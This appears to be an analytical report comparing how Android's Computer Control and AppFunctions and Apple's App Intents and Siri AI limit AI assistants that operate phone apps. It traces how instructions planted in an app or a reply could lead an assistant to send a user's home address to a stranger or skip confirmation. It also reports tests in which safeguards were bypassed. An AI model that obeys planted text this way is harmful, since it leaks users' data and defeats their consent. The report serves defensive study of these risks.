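2. Gemini requests a session for the two apps. Android checks Gemini's permission and role, and compares both apps with the lists. This stops an assistant that the user downloaded, and it stops a fake grocery app. It also keeps Gemini out of the user's banking app, provided the limit to the session's own apps is in force.

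3. The user agrees in the dialog. This stops a session that the user didn't expect, but the dialog asks about apps. It doesn't ask which details Gemini may copy or who may receive them.

4. Gemini opens the grocery app and looks for the old order. Android blocks permission dialogs and should keep out pop-ups from other apps. The screenshots include the home address and the planted text, because both belong to an approved app.

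5. Gemini fills the cart and pauses for payment. It did this when Siddiqui tried it with Zomato, an Indian food delivery app: Gemini found the dish, chose the portion size, added the order to the cart and left the payment to the user. The pause stops an unwanted purchase and gives the user a chance to notice forty litres of milk. If the app shows a delivery time only after payment, the user has to be there in the middle of the task, and Gemini has to continue afterwards.

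6. Gemini opens the messaging app and writes to the flatmate. According to the help page, Gemini "aims to" ask for confirmation before it sends a message. A user who reads the recipient and the text at this point can stop the address from going to the stranger.

7. The session closes and Gemini loses access to both apps until the next one. An order that the user never completed may stay in the cart.

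The permission controls limit where Gemini can go before it reads the message. Whether it then follows the text planted in the message depends on the model and on any filters Google has put around it.

### Two approved apps and one wrong message

If Gemini follows the planted text, the two relevant Android checks are whether it may read the grocery app and whether it may type in the messaging app. Both checks pass because the user agreed to both actions. The message with the home address passes the same checks as the message with the delivery time.

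The per-app grants give Gemini access to each app separately but don't control how data moves between apps. A session with *n* apps has *n*(*n* − 1) routes for data, counting each direction separately, so the sample task has 2 and a session with the full six apps has 30. Most of these routes aren't needed for the task, but some are essential. If no data could pass from the grocery app to the messaging app, for example, Gemini couldn't send the delivery time.

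The address enters Gemini as part of a picture and leaves as typed text, and nothing in Google's documentation suggests that Android tracks where the text came from. Using a separate session for each app wouldn't solve this, because Gemini could carry the address from one session into the next. According to the help page, Gemini can also share information from the chat with *Connected Apps*, which are services linked directly to Gemini.

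The remaining safeguard, confirmation before sending, looks weaker than it could be. Google says Gemini aims to ask for confirmation, but its documentation mentions no Android check that holds every message until the user agrees. A model already misled by planted text might not ask, or might make the message sound harmless. A rule based on the type of action would be more reliable, as the study of fake dialogs argued, though some users would still approve the message without reading it.

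Google could avoid this leak by leaving messaging apps off its list of approved apps. The list already includes two workplace messaging apps, Slack and Microsoft Teams, but a flatmate is more likely to use something else. If the flatmate's app isn't approved, the task fails at the sixth step. The groceries may be on their way, but the user has to look up the delivery time and write the message by hand. This is a minor inconvenience for one order but a bigger problem for the product, because errands that involve more than one app are the ones people want to hand over.

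Excluding messaging apps also protects users less than it seems to. Many delivery apps include chat with drivers or customer service, and Google's help page lists sending messages through these chats and changing delivery addresses among the actions that planted text could cause. Both can happen inside a single approved app. If a messaging app is available as a Connected App, Gemini uses that connection instead of the screen, so the checks of a Computer Control session don't apply to the message.

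Other people may see the home address even without an attack. According to a notice 9to5Google found in a test version of Google's app, if the user has left an account setting called Keep Activity on, trained reviewers look at screenshots from these tasks and Google uses them to improve its services. The user may well have agreed to this long before asking for groceries, and the setting is separate from the session's consent dialog, which covers which apps Gemini may operate on the phone.

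### The controls Google promised

In *Android's Agentic Future*, Google promised several controls beyond those that came with the feature, including a way to turn on app automation for individual apps, due "later this year". This would remove the doubt about what "Always allow" covers and let someone approve a coffee app but not a work calendar. It seems no one had reported its release by early December 2026.

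Google also said that the Privacy Dashboard, Android's record of which apps have used sensitive permissions, would soon show which assistants had been active in the past 24 hours and which apps they had used. At the end of August, *Android 17 QPR2 Beta 4 puts AI agents under supervision* (Mehta and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported that a test version of Android had a new page for agents, but the page was empty and the promised history wasn't there yet.

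The same test version added a different log to the Privacy Dashboard. It records data leaving Private Compute Core, an isolated part of Android that handles features such as live captions and suggested replies (Siddiqui and AssembleDebug, 2026, *New Android 17 QPR2 feature lets you peek inside*). The finished update came out on November 10 (Bonggolto, 2026, *Android 17 QPR2 is here*). There seems to have been no report since then that the assistant history has arrived.

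The history would help a user who finds that Gemini opened an app it had no reason to open. It would help much less with the sample task unless it included the recipient and what Gemini sent, but those details would make the history itself sensitive.

For its third promise, Google said it was building new safeguards against prompt injection into Android, similar to those for auto browse, which lets Gemini carry out tasks on websites in Chrome. *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades* (Sood, 2026) reports that auto browse has protections against planted instructions and asks for confirmation before some sensitive actions. For apps, Google's help page describes similar confirmations, a safeguard against prohibited tasks, and a design that limits Gemini to the apps and actions relevant to the request. Google says these safeguards don't guarantee protection.

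Limiting Gemini to relevant actions is close to what the sample task needs, but Google doesn't explain how Gemini decides what is relevant or whether anything outside the model enforces the limit. There also seems to be no public account of which new safeguards have reached Android itself. Until there is one, tests of other agents are the best available guide, and they suggest that some well-written planted text will get past the safeguards.

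### Who decides what an assistant may operate

Google has a fair case for restricting Computer Control. utzcoz points out that it requires a stricter permission than direct function calls because an assistant that works through the screen can see everything the app shows. Banking malware has abused similar powers that any downloaded app can request. Allowing only a few known assistants gives Google somebody to hold responsible. Google can also limit the target apps at first, starting with tasks such as ordering food, where mistakes are usually minor.

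The requirement that an assistant come with the phone is harder to justify on these grounds, because preinstallation doesn't make a model better at resisting planted text. Google could instead test assistants from any developer and add those that pass to its list, which already identifies apps by their signatures. Google says it wants Android to be an open platform for trusted assistants from other developers, and an EU order also addresses access for rivals.

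Google's control of the target list also affects competition between the target apps. In India, Gemini can order from Zomato and the grocery service Blinkit, but Siddiqui found that their rivals Swiggy and Zepto weren't on the list. There may be a good technical reason, or Google may not have added them yet. Nobody outside Google can easily tell, because the company hasn't published the list or explained how an app gets onto it. Phone makers can't add an excluded app, because they may only remove apps from the list. Publishing the criteria would do little harm to security, since the list is already on people's phones.

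Companies whose apps are on the list may have the opposite complaint, because Google and the user can decide without them that an assistant will operate their app. Google told developers in May that their apps need no changes to become targets, since the assistant works out what to do from screenshots. Users therefore don't have to wait for every restaurant chain to build a connection for Gemini. But Google's guide describes no way for a company to refuse, and no signal that would tell its app whether Gemini or the customer pressed the button. Companies could perhaps opt out through the list of forbidden apps, but Google's reference page doesn't say whether they can ask to be on it.

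A grocery company might want to know when an assistant is operating its app so that it can work out who is to blame for a wrong order or decide whether to ask for an extra check before changing an address. An app that receives an intent can reject the sender, and Android could let target apps reject assistants too. But companies might use this to keep out assistants that make it easier to compare prices or skip advertisements. Google's other framework, AppFunctions, avoids part of this dispute by starting from the functions that an app's developer chooses to declare.

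## Android AppFunctions: assistants calling functions that apps declare

Android's AppFunctions framework lets approved assistants call functions that app developers declare. Computer Control, Android's other framework for assistants, requires nothing from the developers of the apps it operates. With AppFunctions, Gemini can fetch a photo or add a calendar entry without using the app's screen. Apps have long been able to send each other requests through intents, and the flaws in that older system show what AppFunctions has to guard against.

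### Intents and borrowed permissions

An intent that opens a screen usually leaves the last step to the user, but other intents run part of an app in the background without showing anything. A carelessly written app can therefore become a confused deputy for any app that sends it an intent.

*Permission Re-Delegation*, a 2011 paper by Felt, Wang and colleagues, examined how many Android apps were open to this. They define permission re-delegation as an app with a permission performing a privileged task for an app without it. They studied 872 apps: the 16 core apps that came with Android 2.2, the 756 most popular free apps and the 100 most popular paid ones. They counted an app as at risk if it had a dangerous or signature permission and a background component that any other app could reach. This was true of 320 apps, or 37%, including 11 of the 16 core apps.

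An app at risk doesn't necessarily have a usable flaw, so the researchers looked for real flaws by tracing paths through the core apps' code, from the parts open to everyone to the functions that permissions protect. They then built working attacks on 15 flaws in five apps. One flaw let any app switch the phone's Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and GPS on or off through the settings app. Another let any app make the clock sound an endless alarm. The user saw no sign of where the request came from. The researchers' tool missed some kinds of paths, so there were probably more flaws.

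Developers could have prevented this by checking who sent an intent, but of 50 randomly chosen apps with open components, only one did so in its code. Felt and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to add the check, because leaving it out doesn't harm their own app.

Their remedy, IPC Inspection, therefore works without the developer's help. If app *R* sends a message to app *D* at time *t*, Android reduces *D*'s permissions to those that both apps had just before:

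*P*ₜ(*D*) = *P*ₜ₋₁(*D*) ∩ *P*ₜ₋₁(*R*)

A messaging app can't send a text for a game that lacks permission to send texts itself. Android starts a separate copy of the messaging app to handle the game's request, so the user can keep texting in the first copy. This restriction stopped all the attacks the researchers had built.

The rule reduces the permissions of the app that receives a request, but not those of an app that receives a reply. The researchers acknowledged that a malicious reply could lead a privileged app to do something harmful, but accepted the risk because they thought such attacks uncommon and many apps would otherwise stop working. That was reasonable for ordinary code, but the exception matters a great deal for assistants because they pass replies to a language model, which may treat text in them as an instruction.

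AppFunctions also couldn't simply adopt the rule, because it uses re-delegation on purpose. A gallery app uses its own access to photos on behalf of an assistant that may not have that access. Android therefore restricts which assistants can call functions and lets app developers decide which functions to offer them.

### Declaring and finding a function

A developer declares a function with a name, a description in ordinary language, and a type for each input and for the result. One example in *Overview of AppFunctions*, on Google's Android Developers site, creates a calendar event from a text title and a start time, which must be a date and time. Android 16 and later index these declarations on the phone. Google compares AppFunctions to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that lets AI models use outside tools, usually on servers.

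The assistant searches the index, and its model chooses a function and fills in the inputs. Android starts the app in the background if necessary, runs the function and returns the result. Since Android 17, a developer can also make a function available only while a certain screen is open, such as a function that reads the note the user is looking at.

In *Build intelligent Android apps*, Weiss (2026) shows how this works in a sample travel app. The user says, "Add a five-dollar coffee expense to my Paris trip." The assistant calls one function to find the trip and another to add the expense, so the user doesn't have to work through several screens. Weiss tells developers that they choose exactly which features an assistant can use and that the rest of the app's data stays private.

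The sample also shows how easily a function can reveal too much. Its search returns the whole record of a trip, including the names of everyone on it, although the assistant needs only the trip's ID to add a coffee. A developer who wants to keep the names private has to think about what each function returns as well as which functions to declare.

Typed inputs catch some mistakes, such as a date in the wrong format, but not a correctly formatted date that is a week late. An input that accepts text will accept a home address as well as a delivery time. The function's description is another weak point. The developer writes it and the assistant's model reads it, so a dishonest developer could use it to mislead the model before the assistant calls any function.

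### One call to Samsung Gallery

Google's first public example, which Android Developers described in February 2026, was a request to Gemini on Samsung's Galaxy S26: "Show me pictures of my cat from Samsung Gallery." Gemini calls a function in the gallery app and shows the photos in its own window. In the source code available in March, Android made these checks, in this order:

1. Android compares the caller's user ID with the app name it gives. Another app can't pose as Gemini.
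2. On a phone that an employer manages, Android checks whether the employer's policy allows the call.
3. Android checks that Gemini has the EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS permission and a grant to use Samsung Gallery in particular.
4. Android checks that the function is enabled. The gallery app can switch its own functions off at any time.

If the call passes, Android connects to the gallery app, sends it the request, returns the reply and then records the call in a history. An app can grant access to particular files with its reply, so Samsung Gallery could give Gemini the cat photos without giving it access to the rest of the library.

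That is much less than Gemini would get by using the whole screen. To find the photos, it would have to open the gallery and scroll past pictures of other people, documents and anything else the user had photographed. It could also press any button it found, including the one that deletes a photo. Through AppFunctions, it can delete a photo only if Samsung has declared a function for that.

The checks end when the photos arrive. Google suggests that the user might next ask Gemini to text the photos to friends, but the grant for Samsung Gallery does not limit who receives them.

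### Approved assistants and default grants

Google seems to have tightened the rules on which assistants may make such calls. In the March code, EXECUTE_APP_FUNCTIONS was a normal permission, which Android grants automatically, so access was restricted by a list of approved agents instead. The list identified each agent by its name and signing certificate, and Google could update it without a new version of Android. Developers could add agents for testing. Android Developers now describes the permission as privileged and says that Android grants it only to authorised system assistants. An assistant the user downloads can call functions in its own app, but apparently not in other apps.

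Android also keeps a separate grant for each pair of assistant and target app. This is clearer than the "Always allow" button for Computer Control, which may cover every supported app. In the March code, a grant could come from the system, the user or another authority such as an employer, and the user's choice took priority. According to Android Developers' *AppInteractionManager*, newer settings screens can list all the apps that one assistant may use, or all the assistants that may use one app.

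According to Android Developers' *AppFunctionManager*, when someone installs an app whose developer hasn't added support for user control, Android gives the caller "always allow" access to it by default. The user can restrict or block that access later in the settings. This default is a weakness, because someone who installs a notes app may have let Gemini read the notes without seeing a dialog, and has no particular reason to look for the setting. Google says the default is for compatibility and that it will stop honouring the developer's choice in a future version, presumably so that every user gets control.

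For now, the target app's developer decides this, which is odd because a developer who wants the app to work smoothly with Gemini can avoid a prompt by doing nothing.

For apps that do support user control, Android has a reasonable way to limit approval fatigue. The assistant can open a session that names the apps it needs, and Android may ask the user to approve them. The approval can then last for the whole conversation. Android Developers' *AppInteractionSession* explains that a user shouldn't have to approve the same app twice for one task. The session closes automatically after a maximum time, which the documentation doesn't specify.

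Each of these grants covers every function an app declares. If a calendar app declares one function to look up events and another to delete them, a user who approves the app for looking up events has also approved deleting them. Asking about each function separately would bring back many of the prompts that sessions are meant to avoid, but Android could limit the separate prompts to functions that send, delete or pay.

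### What the target app can tell about a call

In the March code, the target app received the calling assistant's name and signature, so a banking app could in principle have refused calls from untrusted assistants. Android Developers' *android.app.appfunctions* states that from Android 17 the name is always blank and the signature unknown, which removes that option. Google had already advised developers to treat all callers alike so that functions behave predictably.

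One benefit of the change is that a shopping app can't block one company's assistant while accepting another's. But the app also depends on Android's rules about who may call. An app that wants stricter limits on a new assistant can only switch the function off for all assistants.

The name would have helped little against planted text, because the call would still come from Gemini even if the text had misled it. Nothing in the request proves that the user wanted it. In the March code, a request could carry a label that marked it as the user's own query, a scheduled task or something else. But the assistant writes the label, and an assistant that treats planted text as the user's request would presumably write "user query".

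Developers can still limit the damage by choosing which functions to declare. A grocery company could declare a function that fills the cart but none that pays, so the user would have to open the app to complete the order.

### The history of calls

Functions run in the background, without a live view like Computer Control's. Android Authority's *Here's how Google is quietly reimagining how you use your Android phone* raised the concern in June that Gemini might pick the wrong contact or buy the wrong thing when nobody checks each step. Users therefore have to rely more on the history to see what happened.

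In the March code, Android recorded these details for each call:

- the assistant and the target app
- the time and duration
- the label for the kind of request
- an identifier that groups calls from the same conversation
- a link back to the conversation

Android kept the entries for seven days and deleted old ones every 24 hours. The link improves on the camera log because a user who finds a strange entry can go back to what led to it.

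However, the record included neither the function's name nor its inputs. A call that read a message would look much like one that sent a message, and a user who wanted to know where an address went would have to rely on the assistant's own account of the conversation. Leaving out the inputs does protect privacy, since a full log would duplicate the user's messages and searches. Android could at least add the function's name, which would reveal much less. Seven days may also be too short for someone who discovers a wrong booking on the day of the trip.

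Google has since reorganised the history. Android Developers' *AppInteractionContract* says that apps with the right permission can read it but gives no retention period, so the seven-day limit may no longer apply. When Liao's *Add AppFunctionAccessHistoryProvider* first opened the history to other software, that software needed permission to manage assistants' access in order to read it. An ordinary user therefore needs a settings screen to see any of the history.

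Such a screen exists, at least partly. According to 9to5Google, a test version of an Android 17 update renamed a monitor in the Privacy Dashboard from "Agent activity" to "AI assistant activity". It is still unclear how much of each call users will see.

### Planted text in a reply

AppFunctions reduces the ways planted text can reach an assistant. If the grocery app in the sample task had a function that returned only the delivery time, as a date and time, the result could not contain the stranger's instruction, and Gemini would never see the product pages or the advertisements.

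But many useful functions have to return text that other people wrote. Google's example is a request to find a noodle recipe in Lisa's email and add the ingredients to a shopping list. The assistant calls the email app's search function, reads the result and calls the shopping app. If the email also contains an instruction to send the user's address to a stranger, the assistant receives that instruction in the same reply as the recipe. IPC Inspection left this kind of malicious reply out of scope. If the assistant has a grant for a messaging app, a later call to that app passes all four of Android's checks.

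Default grants could make this worse. The AppFunctions documentation mentions no limit like Computer Control's six apps per session. If 20 apps on a phone declare functions and Gemini is allowed to use them all, there are 380 routes for data from one app to another. A route into a function that accepts only a date could carry much less data than one into a function that accepts any text.

There seems to be no published security test of AppFunctions. A useful test would measure how often an assistant follows an instruction in a function's reply, and whether it does so less often than when it reads the same words on a screen. The shorter reply might help the model keep to the task, or the model might treat the reply as more reliable because it comes from an approved app.

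### How many apps take part

Google hasn't published a count of apps that offer functions to Gemini. In February, it said that Gemini could already use calendar, notes and task apps from several phone makers, and that Google was working with a small set of developers. The software library that most developers need was still an early test version in July. Google hopes to include more kinds of apps. The Android Developers *AEP guideline*, which covers Google's optional early access program, lists messaging, shopping, health tracking and door-locking apps among the suitable apps.

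*Google opens the floodgates for more connected apps in Gemini and Search* (Rao, 2026) gives the nearest available number, more than 50 connected apps. That count combines Gemini and Google Search and isn't limited to AppFunctions. Companies can also connect their own servers to an assistant, and Android's checks on calls between apps presumably don't apply to traffic between two companies' servers.

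To reach Gemini's users, a developer must declare a function and also submit the app through the Connected Apps Platform, which Google opened in preview in October, at first for developers in the United States. Only registered testers can use the connection until it is published. Google thus controls which apps Gemini can call as well as which assistants can call those apps. By reviewing apps at this stage, Google could catch a misleading description or a function that returns too much, but it doesn't say in its overview what it checks.

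When an app offers no suitable function, Gemini may be able to operate the app's screen instead if the app is on Google's list for Computer Control. Otherwise the user has to do the task by hand. Android Developers' *Connect your app to the Android intelligence system* tells developers that they are "fully in control" with AppFunctions, whereas the preinstalled assistant is in control when it uses the screen. That gives a cautious company a reason to declare functions. But the guide contains no promise that Gemini will then stay off the app's screen, so a bank or shop can't rely on a narrow set of functions to limit what the assistant sees.

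Companies also have a commercial reason to hold back functions from assistants. Android Authority suggests that if assistants do the work, users may stop caring which app completes a task. A delivery company that offers a good ordering function becomes more useful to Gemini's users, but also easier to replace with a competitor that offers one.

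## Apple's App Intents and Siri on iOS

On an iPhone, Siri is the only assistant that Apple allows to operate other apps. Assistants from other companies cannot press those apps' buttons or call their functions. Siri's documented way of working with other companies' apps is App Intents, a framework that lets developers declare the actions and data that Siri and other system features may use. App Intents resembles Android's AppFunctions, but Apple has no equivalent to the list of approved assistants that Google could use to admit a rival.

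### Accessibility tools that only Apple makes

iOS comes with a screen reader, VoiceOver, and with tools for controlling the phone by voice or by switch. They read and operate other companies' apps much as Android's accessibility services do. Outside developers can label the buttons in their own apps so that VoiceOver reads them out correctly, but Apple gives them no public interface for building a screen reader of their own. The settings therefore contain no switch for this power that a scammer could talk someone into flipping.

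A screen broadcast is the nearest thing available to an ordinary app. If the user starts one, the app receives live video of the screen while iOS shows an indicator. An assistant could use the video to give advice, but it couldn't tap anything in another app.

This arrangement makes disabled people depend on Apple when its own tools don't meet their needs. However, 9to5Mac describes a newer version of Voice Control that lets users say what they see, such as "tap the purple folder", which also helps when a developer hasn't labelled a button properly.

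9to5Mac adds, citing the journalist Mark Gurman, that the same underlying abilities are built into the new Siri. In its developer material, Apple still presents declared actions as the way for Siri to act in third-party apps. If Gurman is right, Apple has chosen to restrict Siri to those actions and could lift the restriction without creating a permission that anyone else could request.

### What a developer declares

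An app declares actions, such as deleting a photo or starting a timer, and *entities*, the things the actions apply to, such as a particular photo. The developer defines the inputs of each action and writes the code that carries it out.

An action can open the app or run in the background. Choosing a seat on a plane is easier with the app open. Deleting a photo needs no screen, so iOS can start the app without showing it, run the action and suspend the app again. These background actions are a narrow exception to iOS's usual limits on apps that aren't on screen.

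The developer can also have an action ask the user for confirmation, for instance after calculating a price, and can set an *authentication policy*, which determines whether the action works on a locked phone. The policy matters because anyone holding a locked iPhone can talk to Siri.

Until November, Siri's new language model could use a third-party app's actions only if they followed a *schema*, Apple's template for a common kind of action. Developers found the templates restrictive. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a post on Apple's developer forum, zulfishah asked what to do with actions that didn't closely match any template, such as adding a tag to a contact.

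### Deleting one photo

*Secure your app*, a talk from Apple's June 2026 developer conference, uses the example of Loose Leaf, an invented social network for tea drinkers. Suppose someone is looking at a photo they posted there and tells Siri to delete it.

Loose Leaf's developer has declared a delete action that follows Apple's schema for deleting photos, so Siri's model can choose it as a tool. To fill in the photo, the model must identify which one the user means, and the app can help by marking what each part of its screen represents. Cult of Mac lists these *view annotations*, along with schemas, among the things developers should add for Siri.

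Before acting on the model's choice, iOS passes it to a risk evaluation system, which combines a fixed rating of the action with the current state of the phone. The rating comes from the schema. Deleting things, sending data out and changing shared content count as risky. If the overall risk is high, iOS asks the user to confirm, and if the user declines, Loose Leaf never receives the request.

The schema also sets a minimum authentication policy. Loose Leaf's developer may require the user to unlock the phone in more cases than Apple does, but not fewer. Apple's programming tools will not build an app with a weaker setting.

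After these checks, iOS runs Loose Leaf's own code, which deletes the photo and reports the result to Siri. Siri doesn't have to search the app for a delete button, so it can't press the wrong one.

Android handles an AppFunctions call in nearly the same way, but Google's documented checks don't include anything like the risk evaluation. Android's grant covers a whole app, whereas iOS can let Siri search for photos without interruption but stop it before it deletes something in the same app.

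### Siri reads more than it can change

Siri can view much more on the phone than it can act on. According to MacRumors, Siri in iOS 27 can read text and analyse images on the screen. Users can ask it questions about any app they are in, and have it translate a menu or summarise a page without any work by the app's developer.

Siri can also search what Apple calls *personal context*. When Apple (2026) announced the new version, Siri AI, its examples included finding a restaurant that a friend recommended in a message and a hotel confirmation number in an old email. This search relies on Spotlight, the phone's built-in index, and covers a third-party app only if the developer adds the app's content to the index.

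A stranger can get planted text to Siri in many ways, including through an email or anything shown on the screen. But the stranger has fewer ways to exploit Siri than to exploit an assistant that can press any button, because Siri can do harm in an outside app only through a declared action.

### Released features and announced ones

Apple has announced much more than iPhone owners can use. The table shows Siri AI's progress from its announcement to the next planned step.

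| Date | Step | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| June 8, 2026 | Apple announces Siri AI | Developers, in test versions |
| July 2026 | Siri AI can draw on data from a few outside apps | Testers |
| September 14, 2026 | Apple releases Siri AI, still labelled a beta | Owners of supported iPhones set to English |
| October 26, 2026 | Apple adds languages | Owners who use those languages |
| November 3, 2026 | Siri AI can use custom actions from any app | Developers testing iOS 27.3 |
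| Spring 2027 | Apple plans to accept apps with these custom actions on its store | Later, the apps' customers |

The September release includes personal context, screen awareness, and app actions, according to iClarified's *Apple Launches Siri AI Beta* (2026). It runs on the iPhone 15 Pro, the iPhone 16 and later models. It isn't available in China, and Apple has withheld it from iPhones in the EU.

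Most of Apple's examples of actions use its own apps, such as drafting an email, editing and sharing a set of photos, or adding a recipe to Notes after a text about a potluck. Third-party apps arrived more slowly. Chawake (2026) reported in *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* that the few that worked in July's test version mainly let Siri fetch data, beginning with information about the user's car.

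The November preview removes the requirement to fit a schema. Apple's notice, reproduced in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers* (Tsai, 2026), gives checking a delivery, booking a reservation and placing an order as examples of what developers can now build. So far, developers can only test these features internally. App Store submissions open in spring, according to *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026).

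In the sample task, an ordinary user in early December can ask Siri to text the flatmate, but probably not to reorder last week's groceries in another company's app. Gemini can already do that kind of errand in the apps on Google's list, without the grocery company's help. Siri also won't get deeper control of Apple's own apps until spring 2027, according to the headline of AppleInsider's *Siri AI won't get more control of Apple apps until Spring 2027* (2026).

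### On the phone and on servers

Apple divides Siri's work between the phone and servers. A component called the *system orchestrator* brings together the user's request, the Spotlight index, what is on the screen and the available actions. Apple says the index and the set of actions work entirely on the phone. The language models run partly on the phone and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's system for processing personal data on servers without storing it or letting Apple see it.

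The largest models no longer run in Apple's own data centres. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes moving new work to Google Cloud, on Nvidia hardware. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, quotes Apple's explanation that this is for the most demanding tasks, including "agentic tool-use", and identifies the models there as versions of Gemini. For a complicated task, a server therefore probably chooses the next action and the phone carries it out.

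Before an iPhone sends anything, it checks cryptographic proof of the software the server is running. Crosley explains in *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* that the proof for the most sensitive components must rest on technology from at least two independent vendors, and that iPhones trust only software Apple has approved. Apple publishes this software so researchers can inspect it.

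This is a stronger protection than Android's INTERNET permission, because it limits what happens to data after it leaves the phone. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American (*Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*) that consumers often can't inspect code, but Apple's openness at least lets others check its claims.

Private Cloud Compute protects users from the people who run the servers, but not from a misled assistant. If Siri follows instructions planted in text it reads and sends the user's home address to a stranger, the servers may still have handled the address exactly as Apple promised.

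### Apple's defences against planted text

Apple has known about this risk for some time. When it delayed an earlier version of the new Siri, Willison (2025) guessed in *Apple Is Delaying the 'More Personalized Siri' Apple Intelligence Features* that security was the reason. Siri would combine private data, the ability to act and text from strangers, which Willison called "the worst possible combination". Apple has not confirmed the guess, but in *Secure your app* its engineers cited Willison's account of this combination, the "lethal trifecta".

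The talk distinguishes two results of a successful attack. In *data poisoning*, the attacker changes the details of something the user did ask for. In the sample task, Siri might send the flatmate's message to a stranger. In *action poisoning*, the attacker makes the assistant do something the user didn't ask for, such as sending the stranger a second message. Action poisoning is easier to detect because the extra message has no place in the task, whereas data poisoning looks much like the right action.

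Apple tells developers to start with defences that don't depend on how the model responds. An app can remove personal details before they reach the model, require an unlocked phone, or have the user confirm risky actions. Developers who build their own agents can put a check in front of every tool, so that a payment can't go through until the check has finished. Marking text as untrusted comes second, because a well-written attack may cause the model to ignore the marks. Apple says it used some of these methods in Siri AI but doesn't specify which.

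Apple's confirmation system has an advantage over Google's promise that Gemini "aims to" ask before sending a message. iOS evaluates the risk after the model chooses an action and before the app receives it, so a misled model can't simply skip the confirmation. However, iOS may not ask before every message or deletion. Apple says only that risky actions are more likely to trigger a confirmation, and it hasn't published the rules.

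The state of the phone matters because even setting a timer can be dangerous. Text planted by an attacker could make Siri write another instruction in the timer's label, which Siri would then read when the user later asks for a list of timers. Apple says its system takes such cases into account, presumably by treating actions as riskier after Siri has read something a stranger could have written.

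Ahn and Lee tried a cruder version of that idea on Android, and it blocked every message, legitimate or malicious. Apple can prompt the user instead of blocking, which keeps the assistant useful. The danger is that iOS will prompt too often, since people's attention faded after a few dozen prompts in the experiments with coding agents.

Siri may ask permission to use data as well as to take actions. Crosley, paraphrasing a panel of Apple engineers, reports that Siri requests permission again when a later part of a conversation needs data it hasn't yet used. The panel also described a single isolated program that all user data must pass through on its way to the servers. A permission tied to one conversation is closer to what an assistant needs than one that lasts for months, although it controls what Siri reads more than where the data goes next.

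The November preview could weaken the confirmation system. *Secure your app* explains that an action gets its risk rating from its schema. A custom action has no schema, so Apple needs another way to distinguish a "finish" button that closes a note in one app from one that transfers money in another. If the rating depends on the developer's description, a careless developer could leave users without a confirmation they need.

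The preview also introduces *skills*, files in which a developer explains in ordinary language how Siri should combine several actions. Federico Viticci, an Apple journalist whom Tsai quotes, examined the test software and found that Siri first loads the names and descriptions of the available skills, then the full instructions for the relevant one. This keeps most of an app's text away from the model until it is needed.

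A skill is still text from an outside company that Siri is meant to follow. The closest equivalent in the tests of open-source agents was MobileRun's guide to operating an app, and attacks planted in that guide succeeded every time. Apple can review skills before it accepts an app, and a dishonest developer would risk losing access to the store. That should deter obvious attacks, but reviewers will find it harder to judge ambiguous instructions.

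There is little public evidence on how well all this works. The security organisation RSAC tested the smaller Apple model that runs on the phone and that outside apps can use. Its researchers got past Apple's safeguards in 76% of 100 tests, according to AppleInsider's *On device Apple Intelligence vulnerable to prompt injection techniques*. They reported this to Apple in October 2025, almost a year before Siri AI came out, and did not test Siri's actions and confirmations, so the result can't be used to estimate how often an attacker could make today's Siri send a message. It is still a good reason to follow Apple's advice not to rely on the model alone.

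### Banking malware that cannot press the buttons

There seems to be no public report of a trojan that operates a victim's banking app on an unmodified iPhone, as TrickMo and ToxicPanda do on Android. Spyware such as Pegasus has read other apps' data on iPhones by exploiting flaws in iOS to escape the sandbox. Apple can patch such flaws, whereas FluBot needed only a capability that Android offers to any accessibility service.

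Criminals who target bank customers on iPhones have mostly had to persuade victims to hand something over. GoldPickaxe, which the security firm Group-IB described in 2024, posed as a government app in Thailand. Its operators first distributed it through TestFlight, Apple's service for testing unfinished apps, and later had victims install the kind of profile that companies use to manage employees' phones. The app collected photos, identity documents and videos of the victim's face. Group-IB believes these were used to pass face checks and log in to victims' accounts on the thieves' own phones.

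The SparkCat malware, which Kaspersky described in 2025, got into Apple's App Store inside apps that looked ordinary. The apps had a plausible reason to request access to the user's photos, and they did so through the normal iOS prompt. If the user agreed, SparkCat searched the photos for pictures of the recovery phrases that unlock cryptocurrency wallets.

Neither program could open a banking app and fill in a transfer, so a thief using GoldPickaxe had to log in from another device, which the bank might notice.

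iOS has no interface for controlling other apps, which probably explains much, but not all, of this difference. Apple also makes it much harder to install software from outside its store, which is how most of the fraud malware in Google's study reached Android phones. A version of iOS that allowed screen control only to reviewed apps might have a better record than Android's, but it would also give criminals a reason to get past the reviewers, as SparkCat's developers did.

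Siri AI can now act in other iPhone apps based on what it reads, so an attacker who can't install a trojan might try to mislead Siri instead. The attacker would be limited to the actions that apps declare and would have to get past Apple's confirmations, but wouldn't need to persuade the victim to install anything.

NowSecure's *What AppSec Teams Need to Know About App Intents* (2026) urges companies to list the actions their apps declare and review which ones require confirmation or an unlocked phone. NowSecure sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about these risks. But the advice is sensible, because an action that a developer wrote years ago as a shortcut for careful users may become riskier when a language model can choose it.

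Developers don't yet have fine control over this. Anders Borum, an app developer whom Tsai quotes, welcomes the November changes but wants a way to offer an action to Siri without also offering it in Shortcuts, Apple's app for building fixed sequences of actions. He wants this for convenience, but separate lists of actions would also help a developer who trusts people to combine actions in Shortcuts and is less sure about Siri.

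### Why outside assistants cannot do the same

Apple (2026) gave its main argument for keeping these powers to itself when it explained why it was withholding Siri AI from iPhones in the EU. Apple said the regulators' reading of EU law would require it to let every virtual assistant access people's private data and operate the apps on their phones.

Android's banking trojans and the tests of open-source agents give this argument considerable support. Apple can also point to the guarantees of Private Cloud Compute, which runs on its own servers. Crosley reports that these guarantees don't cover outside models, so an iPhone user who gave a rival assistant the same data would have to trust that company's privacy policy.

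These are stronger reasons to restrict what an assistant can do than to allow only Apple's. Siri AI also combines access to private data, exposure to strangers' text and the ability to act, and Apple describes planted instructions as an unsolved research problem. Apple could let an outside assistant call declared actions without showing it the screen, and put each call through the same risk evaluation. That evaluation is based on the action and the state of the phone, so it could in principle work with any company's model. The assistant would still receive whatever data the actions returned, and Apple would have to decide which companies to trust with it.

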